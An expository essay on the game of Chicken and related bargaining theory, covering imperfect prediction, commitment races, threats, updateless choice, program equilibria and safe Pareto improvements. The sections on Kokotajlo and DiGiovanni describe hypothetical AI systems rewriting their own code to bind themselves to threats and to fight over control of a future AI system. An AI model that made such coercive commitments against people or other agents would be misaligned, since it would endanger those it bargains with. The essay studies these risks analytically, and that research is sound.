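Real predictors make mistakes, and a driver who relies on the other's foresight will crash if it fails. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) shows how to calculate when the risk is worth taking. In the paper's model, one player forecasts the other's choice correctly with probability p, which is above one half, and makes the best reply to the forecast. The other player knows p and knows that the predictor will act on the forecast, but doesn't know the forecast itself.

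Brams and Kilgour apply this method to eight games in which accurate forecasts lead both players to a good outcome. Chicken is not one of them, but the same calculation works there. If Column goes straight, Row foresees it with probability p and swerves, and otherwise she goes straight and they crash. If he swerves, she foresees it with probability p and goes straight, and otherwise she swerves as well. His options are therefore worth

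- go straight: 4p + x(1 − p)
- swerve: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

He does better to go straight if

p > (3 − x)/(5 − x).

When x = 1, the threshold is 1/2, so Column has a reason to go straight if Row's forecast is any better than a coin toss. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same threshold for a smaller version of the bargaining game, where a player can safely ask for 1 or gamble on 2. When x = −10, the threshold is 13/15, or about 0.87, so Column needs to be fairly sure that Row will foresee his move.

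Row gets 3 + p on average if Column swerves, and 2p + x(1 − p) if he goes straight.

| Accuracy of Row's forecasts | Her payoff, x = 1 | Her payoff, x = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 (Column goes straight) | 3.6 (Column swerves) |
| 0.8 | 1.8 (Column goes straight) | 3.8 (Column swerves) |
| 0.9 | 1.9 (Column goes straight) | 0.8 (Column goes straight) |
| 1 | 2 (Column goes straight) | 2 (Column goes straight) |

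When x = −10, improving Row's accuracy from 80% to 90% lowers her payoff by 3 units. Below the threshold, her mistakes benefit her because Column can't rely on her to swerve, so he swerves himself. Just above it, he relies on her to swerve, but she still makes enough mistakes that they crash about one time in ten. Further gains in accuracy raise her payoff by preventing crashes, but never above 2.

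### Should the predictor act on her forecasts?

The calculation assumes that Row always acts on her forecast, but a player who maximises her payoff might not. With an accuracy of 90% and x = −10, she can work out that Column will go straight, so she gets 2 instead of 0.8 if she ignores the forecast and swerves. With an accuracy of 80%, she can work out that he will swerve, so she gets 4 instead of 3.8 if she always goes straight. In both cases she already knows his move, so the forecast can't help her, and following it when it is wrong lowers her payoff.

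Brams and Kilgour allow for a predictor who cannot make this deduction because she may not know the other player's payoffs. But she should not always follow the forecast. Suppose that Row starts with no opinion and a 90% accurate forecast indicates that Column will swerve. She is now 90% sure that Column will swerve, but when x = −10, going straight is worth the risk only if she is more than 92% sure. She should therefore swerve whatever the forecast is.

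The same difficulty arises in games where one player moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. In an equilibrium where the first mover makes a definite choice, the second mover already knows what it is and attributes any different observation to noise. Since her reply is fixed, the first mover can switch to whatever suits him best against it. The only definite choices possible in equilibrium are therefore those that would be in equilibrium if neither player saw the other's move.

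This is a problem for some of the games that Brams and Kilgour do analyse. In their model of the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme between 2012 and 2015, Iran most wants to develop weapons without being attacked, but it would rather refrain and be left alone than develop them and be attacked. Israel wants to attack only if Iran is developing weapons. With the four outcomes valued from 1 to 4, Iran does better to refrain if Israel's forecasts are more than 75% accurate. But if Israel were certain that Iran was refraining, it would dismiss any forecast to the contrary as a mistake. Iran could then develop weapons safely, so it would no longer refrain.

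Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. In the mixed equilibrium of the Iranian example, if Israel's forecasts are 90% accurate, Iran refrains from developing weapons 90% of the time, and Israel attacks in 62.5% of the cases in which it forecasts weapons. Because Iran sometimes does develop them, Israel has reason to take the forecasts seriously. As the forecasts approach perfection, Iran refrains almost all the time. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with any number of players, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome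 of the game without noise survives when the noise is small.

In Chicken, Bagwell's argument does not rule out Column's advantage, because the outcome he wants is already an equilibrium. If Row swerves whatever her forecast, his best reply is to go straight, and she has no reason to change. But noise restores the equilibrium that Row prefers. If she is certain that Column will swerve, she treats a forecast that he will go straight as an error and goes straight herself. He knows this, so he swerves. If her foresight were perfect, she would know that such a forecast was right and would swerve to avoid a crash.

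Row would need extraordinary confidence that Column will swerve to hold her course against a forecast that he will go straight. Suppose that x = −10 and the forecast is 99% accurate. Row will hold her course only if, after seeing the forecast, she still puts the probability that he will swerve above 12/13. For that, she must have put the odds of his swerving above 1,188 to 1 before she saw the forecast, so a driver with any real doubt about her opponent would give way.

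Experiments also suggest that people don't dismiss good signals as easily as Bagwell predicted. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested his prediction in four versions of a game like his, with signals of differing quality, and found no support for it among experienced players. In practice, players are rarely certain of each other's choices beforehand, so even a noisy signal is worth heeding.

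### Buying a look

Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, study games in which one player can pay an "oracle" for a chance to see the other player's move. The more she pays, the more likely she is to get an answer. The answer is always correct, so she never has to doubt it. Her opponent knows that she may get one.

Young and Belmonte prove that an equilibrium in which both players make definite choices remains an equilibrium when players can buy a look at each other's move, and that neither player buys one. A look would only confirm what the player already knew. Chicken therefore keeps its two equilibria in which one driver yields.

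If both drivers know that Row has a fixed chance I of a free look, and x = 1, there is still a mixed equilibrium as long as I is below 1/3. In it, Column swerves half the time. Row gets 3 on average when she has a look and 2.5 when she doesn't, so her expected payoff is 2.5 + 0.5I. To keep Column from exploiting her looks, she has to go straight more often when she can't see his choice. If I is 0.2, for example, she does so 75% of the time.

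If I, the probability that she sees his move, is above 1/3, she can no longer deter him. Even if she always went straight when she hadn't seen his move, Column would expect 4I + (1 − I) from going straight, which is more than the 2 he would get by swerving. He therefore always goes straight, and her payoff falls to 2. For a crash payoff of x, the limit is (2 − x)/(4 − x), which is 6/7 when x = −10. So the paradox arises not only when a player trusts unreliable forecasts but also when all her information is true, provided that she gets it often enough.

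Young and Belmonte found a similar pattern in a guessing game between A and B, which B can decline to play. If A guesses B's choice, A gets 4 and B loses 1. Otherwise, A gets nothing and B gets 2. If both choose at random, A averages 2 and B averages 0.5. If A always sees B's choice, B would lose every time, so B declines and both get 0. A would like to promise not to look, but he cannot forget what he has seen. A small chance of seeing B's choice helps A, but he does worse when looking becomes so easy that B is afraid to play.

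### Games in which foresight helps

Foresight cannot hurt a player whose interests are directly opposed to her opponent's, even if he knows about it. She can always ignore it and randomise as she would have without it, which guarantees her the same average payoff whatever he does. But in Chicken the most Row can guarantee herself is 2, by swerving, and she gets only that when her opponent knows she can foresee his move.

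The simplest example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In a version that Young and Belmonte use, A wins 1 from B if both pick the first option, 2 if both pick the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Without foresight, both players randomise and A averages 2/3. If A can foresee B's choice and B knows it, B picks the first option to limit the loss, and A gets 1. If B didn't know and kept randomising, A would average 4/3. A's foresight is worth more when it is secret, but unlike in Chicken, A still gains when B knows about it.

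In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2024) lets both players scout each other's preparations in a game of this kind and change their plans until both are willing to go ahead. If one player reads the other correctly 3/4 of the time and is read correctly 2/3 of the time, she wins 60% of the games. Kuhle opens with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who noticed that the position of Boris Becker's tongue before a serve showed where the ball would go.

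A server who learned of such a habit would try to hide it, and Kuhle shows how players can use decoys to mislead an opponent's scouts. In Chicken, Column would do the opposite. Once he has decided to go straight, he wants Row's forecast to be right and would gladly help her improve it.

In other games, both players can gain when one foresees the other's move and the other knows it. *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2019) considers two firms that sell similar products, where the second has a spy who reports the first's price. Suppose that neither firm has any costs, and that the number of units each sells is 10 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices without seeing each other's, both charge 10 and earn 100. If the first firm knows that the second will see its price, it charges 15, because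 a high price will encourage the second to charge more too. The second then charges 12.5. The first earns 112.5 and the second earns about 156.

Firms that compete in this way have a second-mover advantage. The firm that sets its price first gains by choosing a higher price, since its rival will then charge more too, but the rival gains even more by slightly undercutting it. In Chicken, by contrast, the driver who moves first gains by being more aggressive, since the other will give way. Fan and colleagues note that Bagwell's objection also applies to the spy, because a second firm that could already work out the first firm's price would ignore a noisy report. The report is useful if the first firm's costs are private, because its price then depends on something the second firm doesn't know.

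Whether Row benefits from foresight that Column knows she has therefore depends on what her best replies encourage Column to do. Brams and Kilgour apply this point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Many analysts have treated the crisis as a game of Chicken. In that game, the United States would back down if it foresaw that the Soviet Union would keep its missiles in place, so accurate American forecasts would encourage the Soviets to keep them.

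Brams and Kilgour argue that the American preferences were different, and that the United States would rather maintain its naval blockade if the Soviets were going to withdraw their missiles and bomb the missiles if the Soviets were going to keep them. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), withdrawing is worth 3 to the Soviets if the Americans foresee it and 2 if they don't. Keeping the missiles is worth 1 if the Americans foresee it and 4 if they don't. The Soviets therefore do better to withdraw if the American forecasts are more than 50% accurate. A predictor who would rather fight than yield to aggression gains if her opponent knows that she can foresee it.

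The evidence for those preferences includes President Kennedy's offer to lift the blockade if the missiles were removed, and his brother Robert's statement that the United States would remove the bases if the Soviets did not. The offer is good evidence that the Americans did not want to bomb missiles that were already leaving. Robert's statement is weaker evidence, since a government that secretly meant to back down would have had good reason to say the same. If the United States would have backed down, the game was Chicken after all, and better American intelligence would have made the Soviets more likely to leave the missiles where they were.

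## When both sides try to commit first

Throwing out a steering wheel wins a game of Chicken only if the other driver still has his. Suppose Row checks before throwing out hers and sees that Column's is already gone. She swerves and gets 2. If Column knows she always checks first, he can throw out his wheel and rely on her to swerve, much as he could rely on her foresight in the paradox of omniscience. Each driver would therefore rather commit without looking, and if both do, they crash.

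Suppose each driver decides whether to throw out the wheel without seeing the other's choice. If both keep their wheels, they play ordinary Chicken and reach the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2.5 to each when x = 1.

| | Column keeps his wheel | Column throws it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps her wheel** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 4 |
| **Row throws it out** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs have the same order as those of Chicken, so the drivers are playing Chicken over who commits. Row does better to throw out her wheel if she thinks Column is more than 40% likely to keep his. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver keeps the wheel 40% of the time and has an expected payoff of 2.2, and the cars collide 40% of the time. The cars would collide only 25% of the time if the wheels could not be removed. When x = −10, removable wheels roughly double the chance of a crash, from 1 in 169 to 1 in 85.

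Both sides can end up committed even if they don't commit at the same moment. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before learning that their demands clash. Either could promise to withdraw if that happened, but an opponent who knew about the promise would have a reason to demand more.

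Players who bargain over an amount must also choose how much to demand. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) studies two players who divide one unit of a good. Each can commit to a share, which slightly lowers their payoff, or stay flexible and accept whatever the other has committed to. If both are flexible, they divide the good according to a status quo. If their commitments add up to more than the whole, both get nothing.

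In a single round of Pei's game, any player who commits demands everything. Staying flexible is better than committing to the status quo share or less, so anyone who commits demands more than the status quo share. Two such demands always clash. A moderate demand is therefore as likely to cause a conflict as an extreme one, and it gets less from a flexible opponent.

Repetition can change this. If each agreement becomes the status quo for the next round, a player who gives in sets a precedent that hurts them in later rounds. Pei proves that when players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every round. There are also worse equilibria, so repetition doesn't guarantee fair demands.

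Commitments are less dangerous if they do not last. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that wear off at random. The negotiators start with incompatible demands and wait, then agree once one commitment has lapsed. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta) assumes that players can back down, but at a penalty. Players who are familiar with each other then agree immediately, though other equilibria involve delay. Rival attempts at commitment therefore need not end in disaster, but these results hardly apply to drivers who cannot put their steering wheels back.

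### Kokotajlo's commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents he calls "consequentialists" will want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that this haste can be disastrous. He uses the word narrowly, for agents that choose entirely on the basis of expected consequences and do not care how their present options arose, even if someone created them out of malice.

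According to Kokotajlo, consequentialists in this sense are both bullies and cowards. If A in the worked threat game is one and expects B to pay without retaliating, she will commit to punishing him if he refuses. If B is one too, he will pay, because losing 2 is better than losing 5 and he does not care that A created the danger to get paid. Concern for reputation can restrain both. A child may refuse to give a bully his lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying, but Kokotajlo thinks this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or future encounters matter too little.

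Which agent moves first depends on what each knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent moves second if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, and it may learn this just by thinking carefully about what the other would do. The agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish bullying but turn out to define it differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

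These standards can conflict. Suppose that A and B are dividing 12 units and that B has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 8 and B 4, which is two thirds of the most each could get. If A has committed to fighting unless she gets 8, and B has committed to fighting unless he gets 6, they will fight even though a respectable theory of fairness supports each demand.

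An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this outcome and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may act on them before they are wise enough to do so. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI system could alter its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks readers to imagine that she could have committed to doing it. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big. He identifies a real incentive but doesn't establish how often it would outweigh the reasons for caution.

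### Refusing threats

B could also commit himself first, by adopting a policy of never paying. Suppose that every threatener can bind herself. Some of them predict each target's reply and threaten only those who will pay. The rest, a share r, threaten everyone. If B is known to pay, they all threaten him and he loses 2 each time. If he is known to refuse, the predictors leave him alone and the others punish him, so he loses 5r on average. Refusing is better if

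5r < 2,

which means that fewer than 40% of threateners threaten everyone.

This is the same figure as Ellsberg's critical risk, but here B chooses a policy before any threat has arrived, and the policy's value includes the benefit of preventing threats. Whether it is rational for B to refuse once A has made a binding threat is a separate question.

Whether B benefits from refusing threats also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the predictors are right only 90% of the time, some of them will threaten him by mistake, and refusing is better for him only if r is below about 30%. Even if every threatener uses predictions, refusing is better only if those predictions are more than about 71% accurate. B also needs to distinguish threats from warnings. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying rent can let the flat to somebody else, so she will not leave him alone just because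 she foresees that he won't pay.

The calculation treats r as fixed, but threateners can choose whether to use predictions. DiGiovanni raised this problem in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). A target who refuses unconditionally hopes that threateners will adapt to his policy, and does not adapt to theirs because they could then exploit him. A threatener can reason the same way and make threats regardless of the target's policy.

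The table gives A's payoff first and assumes that both sides know each other's policies.

| | B pays anyone who threatens him | B refuses everyone | B pays only those who would threaten him regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A threatens only those who will pay** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A threatens regardless** | 2, −2 | −1, −5 | 2, −2 |

If A adapts to B's policy, B does best to refuse everyone, since A will then leave him alone. If B adapts to A's policy, A does best to threaten regardless, since B will then pay. Each wants the other to adapt, and if neither does, they get −1 and −5.

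Refusing may still be B's best policy, but the symmetry objection means that he needs evidence about the threateners he is likely to meet. He cannot infer from their intelligence that they will leave him alone. With these payoffs, A is in the stronger position. She gains by threatening regardless of the target's policy as long as fewer than two thirds of targets refuse, whereas B gains by refusing only if fewer than 40% of threateners ignore his policy.

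### Updateless choice

An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looked best before it received some information, and follows it even if the information makes a different act look better. An ordinary maximiser swerves when she sees Column's steering wheel fly out of the window. An updateless Row responds in the way she would have judged best before the game began. If she thought then that most drivers would throw out their wheels only if they expected her to yield, her best policy may have been to hold her course. If so, she holds it even after seeing the wheel. She gets the benefits of commitment without a commitment device, provided that other drivers know how she chooses.

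Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. DiGiovanni grants that being updateless could prevent some foolish commitments. An updateless agent doesn't have to settle all its policies quickly, because it can keep thinking and later do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. But if two updateless agents both ignore information that would weaken their bargaining positions, each ignores the other's demand, and they are playing simultaneous Chicken again.

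Suppose that x = −10 and that each driver starts out 95% sure that the other will yield. Going straight then has an expected payoff of 3.3 for each of them, and swerving has one of 2.95. Both therefore go straight, and neither swerves on seeing the other go straight, so they crash. Both then wish they had avoided the crash, although the risk was worth taking given what each believed at the start.

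The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, argued that agents would not have to hurry, because an agent can think about its commitment for as long as it likes if it does not work out what the other has committed to. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Both agents would then choose moderate demands, because each would know that the other was also choosing blind.

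The post also proposed penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. In general, if both demand d%, each keeps 200 − 3d, so two demands of 60% leave each side with 20%. The second penalty is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a pushover, knowing that it would still get 49% from anyone else.

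Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do better by making an exception and yielding to opponents who had committed themselves before they could have known about the exception, since it could not have encouraged them to commit. But if agents reason like this, committing early and blindly may be the best strategy after all, and the race to commit first starts again. The author still thought that graded penalties could stop a small clash from becoming a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

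### Programs that read each other's code

Each side can instead make its commitment depend on the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work on both unconditional and conditional commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither prisoner can bring about mutual silence just by ruling out some of his own options, but the two can do it if each commits to stay silent provided the other has made the same commitment.

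Computer programs can make such commitments precise. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns a move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains.

In Chicken, both players could submit a program that goes straight unless the other program is identical, in which case a public coin toss decides who swerves. Each player's expected payoff is then 3. A player who submits a different program faces a car that is going straight and gets at most 2, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

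Unfortunately, the same method works with an unfair coin. If the coin favours Row nine times out of ten, she expects 3.8 and Column expects 2.2, which is still more than he could get by submitting something else. So the players can still disagree, now about which program to submit rather than who should swerve. If each submits a program with a coin that favours them, the programs don't match and the cars crash.

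Requiring identical code is also fragile, because a trivial difference in wording would make both players crash. The online post *Modal Chicken* instead considers programs that try to prove theorems about each other, using a branch of logic that deals with what a formal system can prove. SwerveBot always swerves and NerveBot never does. CarefulBot is meant to swerve if and only if its opponent does not. One way to do this is to go straight if it can prove that its opponent will swerve, and swerve otherwise. This version swerves against a copy of itself because it cannot prove that the copy will swerve. Such a proof would make both of them go straight, which would contradict the proof.

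AstuteBot is more ambitious. It goes straight if it can prove that its opponent would be able to prove this and would swerve as a result. The post's author presents the proofs tentatively, but if they are right, the programs on the left of the table get these payoffs when x = 1:

| | Against SwerveBot | Against NerveBot | Against CarefulBot | Against AstuteBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SwerveBot** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
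| **NerveBot** | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **CarefulBot** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **AstuteBot** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

AstuteBot does at least as well as CarefulBot against every opponent here, and two copies of it avoid a crash. But a player choosing between AstuteBot and NerveBot faces the original game of Chicken, with the same payoffs.

### Giving in some of the time

A player who always yields invites demands, while one who never yields crashes whenever someone makes a demand anyway. She can instead yield just often enough that demands do not pay. Suppose that going straight against a driver who swerves is worth 5, a crash is worth −100, and a fair coin toss would be worth 2 to each driver. If Row yields to a committed opponent 97% of the time, he expects

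0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85.

He would have done better to accept the coin toss. Row, meanwhile, crashes in only 3% of these encounters instead of all of them.

The same method works for dividing money. Suppose A offers B $4 out of $10 and keeps $6. If B thinks $5 is fair, B can accept with a probability just below 5/6. A then expects slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by offering less than $5. An offer of $1 would leave A with $9, so B can accept it with a probability just below 5/9.

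The policy deters only people who know about it before they commit. With the standard payoffs and x = −10, Row can yield up to about 93% of the time without making it profitable to demand more than the fair share of 3. If she yields 92% of the time against a driver who will go straight whatever she does, she expects 1.04, compared with 2 if she always yielded. She gains nothing from that loss if the driver committed without considering how she would respond.

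Row also needs to know how much her opponent minds a crash. If she wrongly believes a crash is worth −100 to him, she will think it safe to yield 99% of the time. If it is really worth −10, he expects 3.86 from going straight, so her policy encourages him to do so. The players may also disagree about fairness. If A believes that $6 is her fair share and B believes in equal shares, they will lose about one deal in six even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

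DiGiovanni discusses a general version of this proposal, in which an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the others choose their policies in response to it. He doubts either will happen, because the agents may have learned to bargain with different kinds of opponents and reached different conclusions about what works.

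He also considers a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, for agents who disagree about fairness. Each first proposes the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. If the other side rejects this, it offers 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. The two sides meet at an outcome that is worse for both than an immediate agreement but better than a fight. Neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, because every concession also makes the other side worse off.

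DiGiovanni objects that an agent who expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, because taking part would make the opponent less afraid of a fight and it might then demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the agent had refused, which may be hard.

### Making conflict less costly

Two drivers could also settle the matter with a coin toss, which is worth 3 to each on average. Neither would have a reason to disobey the result if the other was going to follow it. But *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that the drivers may not agree to toss the coin. If Row thinks she has a 70% chance of making Column swerve, and expects to swerve herself otherwise, she values the game at 3.4, which is more than the coin toss is worth. Column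 may be just as confident. Even a driver who doubts she would win has a reason to claim otherwise, in the hope of better terms.

A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this dispute because the players do not have to agree on who would have won. It is a change to how they bargain that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) presents the idea as a choice between two games that Alice and Bob might play tomorrow. An adviser can sometimes tell that one game would turn out better for both without knowing how they would play either game.

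The idea grew out of *surrogate goals*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. In the threat game, B could hand his decisions to a representative who strongly dislikes some harmless event and gives in to threats of that event as readily as B would give in to real ones. If threatening the harmless event is slightly easier for A, she will threaten that instead. She gets paid as often as before, but if she carries out her threat, B suffers no real harm.

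Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a different method. The drivers first commit to a particular outcome for each possible pair of words, then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. In one example, a crash is worth −9 to each driver, yielding is worth 1, mutual swerving 3 and winning 5. One driver also has a third option, which gives the other driver 8 and herself 0. She would never choose it in the ordinary game, but by combining it with side payments, the drivers can replace each of their original payoffs v with 0.5v + 2.5. A crash is then worth −2 to each, yielding 3, mutual swerving 4 and winning still 5. Rescaling the payoffs in this way should not change the drivers' choices, and it makes no outcome worse for either of them.

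This does not work with the standard payoffs, even if the players can pay each other. In each of the three outcomes without a crash, the payoffs add up to 6, the most that the players can share, so any change that helps one player hurts the other. Rescaling the payoffs cannot change the payoff of a crash either if it leaves the payoffs of 2, 3 and 4 unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. When x = −10, the players can agree that if both write "dare", they will actually swerve and then pay the outsider 13 units each. Each is left with 3 − 13 = −10, exactly as if they had crashed, so they have the same reasons as before to write "swerve". But they can sell the right to receive those 26 units before they play. In the mixed equilibrium, both write "dare" 1 time in 169, so a buyer who expects this would pay up to 26/169, or about 0.15. Splitting that amount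 equally raises each player's expected payoff from about 2.92 to exactly 3.

The scheme requires that the players can pay the outsider and that the outsider has no influence over how they play. The sale price must also not affect the players' beliefs about each other, which they can ensure by keeping it secret until afterwards. The scheme might suit two companies in a costly dispute, but two drivers could hardly arrange a payment as bad for them as a fatal collision.

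*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies another kind of safe Pareto improvement, which agents can use if they read each other's code. Each agent keeps its original demand but adds an instruction to *renegotiate* if the demands clash. In an example from the research agenda, one side demands 50% of the control over a future AI system and the other demands 80%, backed by a doomsday device. If both have agreed to renegotiate, they still reach no deal and struggle for control, but without the device. They could also simulate a war and abide by the result.

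Making conflict less harmful can, however, encourage players to risk it. Suppose two drivers arrange that if both go straight, they get 2 each instead of crashing. Going straight is now at least as good as swerving whatever the other driver does, so two drivers who would both have swerved and got 3 each may both go straight and get 2 each. The arrangement is safe only if it doesn't change how the drivers behave.

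DiGiovanni therefore suggests that an agent should make the same demands it would make if the other side had refused to take part. He and his colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to join such a scheme and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. But they assume that agents choose their commitments independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. They also assume that an agent doesn't expect opponents who stay out of the scheme to bargain harder against those who join.

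The players also have to agree on which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because they give the players more ways to divide the gains.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he worries that the systems or their developers could rule these out by mistake. For example, a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the agent may set its demands knowing that the threats it provokes will target something it does not really care about.

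## What it is worth to know the opponent's type

Whether Row should commit herself, hold her course or yield depends on what type of driver Column is. Finding out his type cannot hurt her if he will behave the same way whatever she knows about him, but it can hurt her if he learns that she can tell his type.

### A driver whose type is fixed

If Column behaves the same way whether or not Row knows Column's type, knowing it cannot make Row worse off on average. She can always ignore the information and do what she would have done without it.

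The statistician David Blackwell turned this observation into a theorem in 1953. It compares sources of information, such as two forecasts of the same weather. One source is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it by adding random errors to the other's reports. For example, if a forecast is right 90% of the time and someone reverses one report in eight at random, the result is right 80% of the time. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, state the theorem for finitely many possible states and reports. One source is at least as good as another for every decision a person might face if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

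To apply this to Chicken, suppose that Column is a committed type with probability m and otherwise swerves. If x = 1 and Row does not know his type, her options are worth

- swerve: 2m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − m
- go straight: m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m

If she knows his type, she swerves against a committed driver and goes straight against the others, so her expected payoff is 2m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 2m. This exceeds the expected payoff of her better uninformed option by the smaller of m and 1 − m. Knowing his type is therefore worth at most 1/2, a maximum reached when he is equally likely to be of either type.

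Knowing Column's type has value only when it changes what Row does. If m is below 1/2, she would have gone straight without the information, so it saves her from a crash whenever Column is committed. If m is above 1/2, she would have swerved, so it gets her 4 instead of 3 whenever Column is not committed.

For any other crash payoff x, knowing the opponent's type is worth the smaller of (2 − x)m and 1 − m, where m is the share of drivers who are committed. When x = −10, this value is greatest if only one driver in 13 is committed. At that share, the risk of meeting a committed driver is just high enough to make Row indifferent between swerving for everyone and driving straight.

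| Probability that Column is committed | Value of knowing his type, x = 1 | Value of knowing his type, x = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1/13 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An unreliable report may be worth nothing. Suppose that x = 1, that 20% of drivers are committed, and that Row has a report on Column's type that is right 80% of the time. Only half the drivers reported as committed actually are, because the report correctly labels 16% of all drivers as committed and wrongly labels another 16% the same way. At even odds, Row has no reason to change course. A report that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.1 to her. Errors lower the value of the report, but not below zero, consistent with Blackwell's theorem.

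### When Column knows that Row can read him

Now suppose that 20% of drivers are committed from the start and the rest can choose to commit themselves. Only someone who can read types can see whether a driver is committed. If Row cannot read types, she goes straight, because that is worth 3.4 to her and swerving is worth 2.8. None of the other drivers commits himself, because one who did would crash into her and get 1 instead of 2.

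If Row can read types and Column knows it, he gets 4 if he commits himself, because she sees this and swerves, but only 2 if he doesn't, because she then goes straight. Every driver in Column's role therefore commits, and Row gets 2. Her ability to read types would have raised her payoff by 0.2 if the drivers had not reacted to it. Instead, it lowers her payoff by 1.4, much as foreseeing a single move can leave her worse off when Column knows she can do it.

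Row can still ignore what she learns, but that no longer protects her. To keep Column from committing, she would have to convince him that she would go straight even after seeing that he was committed, but he knows that she would rather swerve.

Ignorance can thus have the same effect as a commitment. A driver who cannot tell which opponents are committed cannot swerve for them alone, just as a driver without a steering wheel cannot swerve at all. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) proves a formal equivalence between information and options. Giving a player more information gives her more strategies, since she can make her choice depend on what she learns, and any enlargement of her set of strategies can be represented as an increase in her information. Extra options and extra knowledge never harm someone who faces only chance, but both can harm a bargainer, as Schelling's examples show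 for options.

### Information that everybody receives

Better public information can also make people worse off, as Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy one of their harvests, with equal odds for each, and plan to sign an agreement to share the harvest that survives. If an accurate forecast reaches both before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Both would have preferred a certain half to an even chance of everything or nothing, so both would have chosen beforehand to suppress the forecast.

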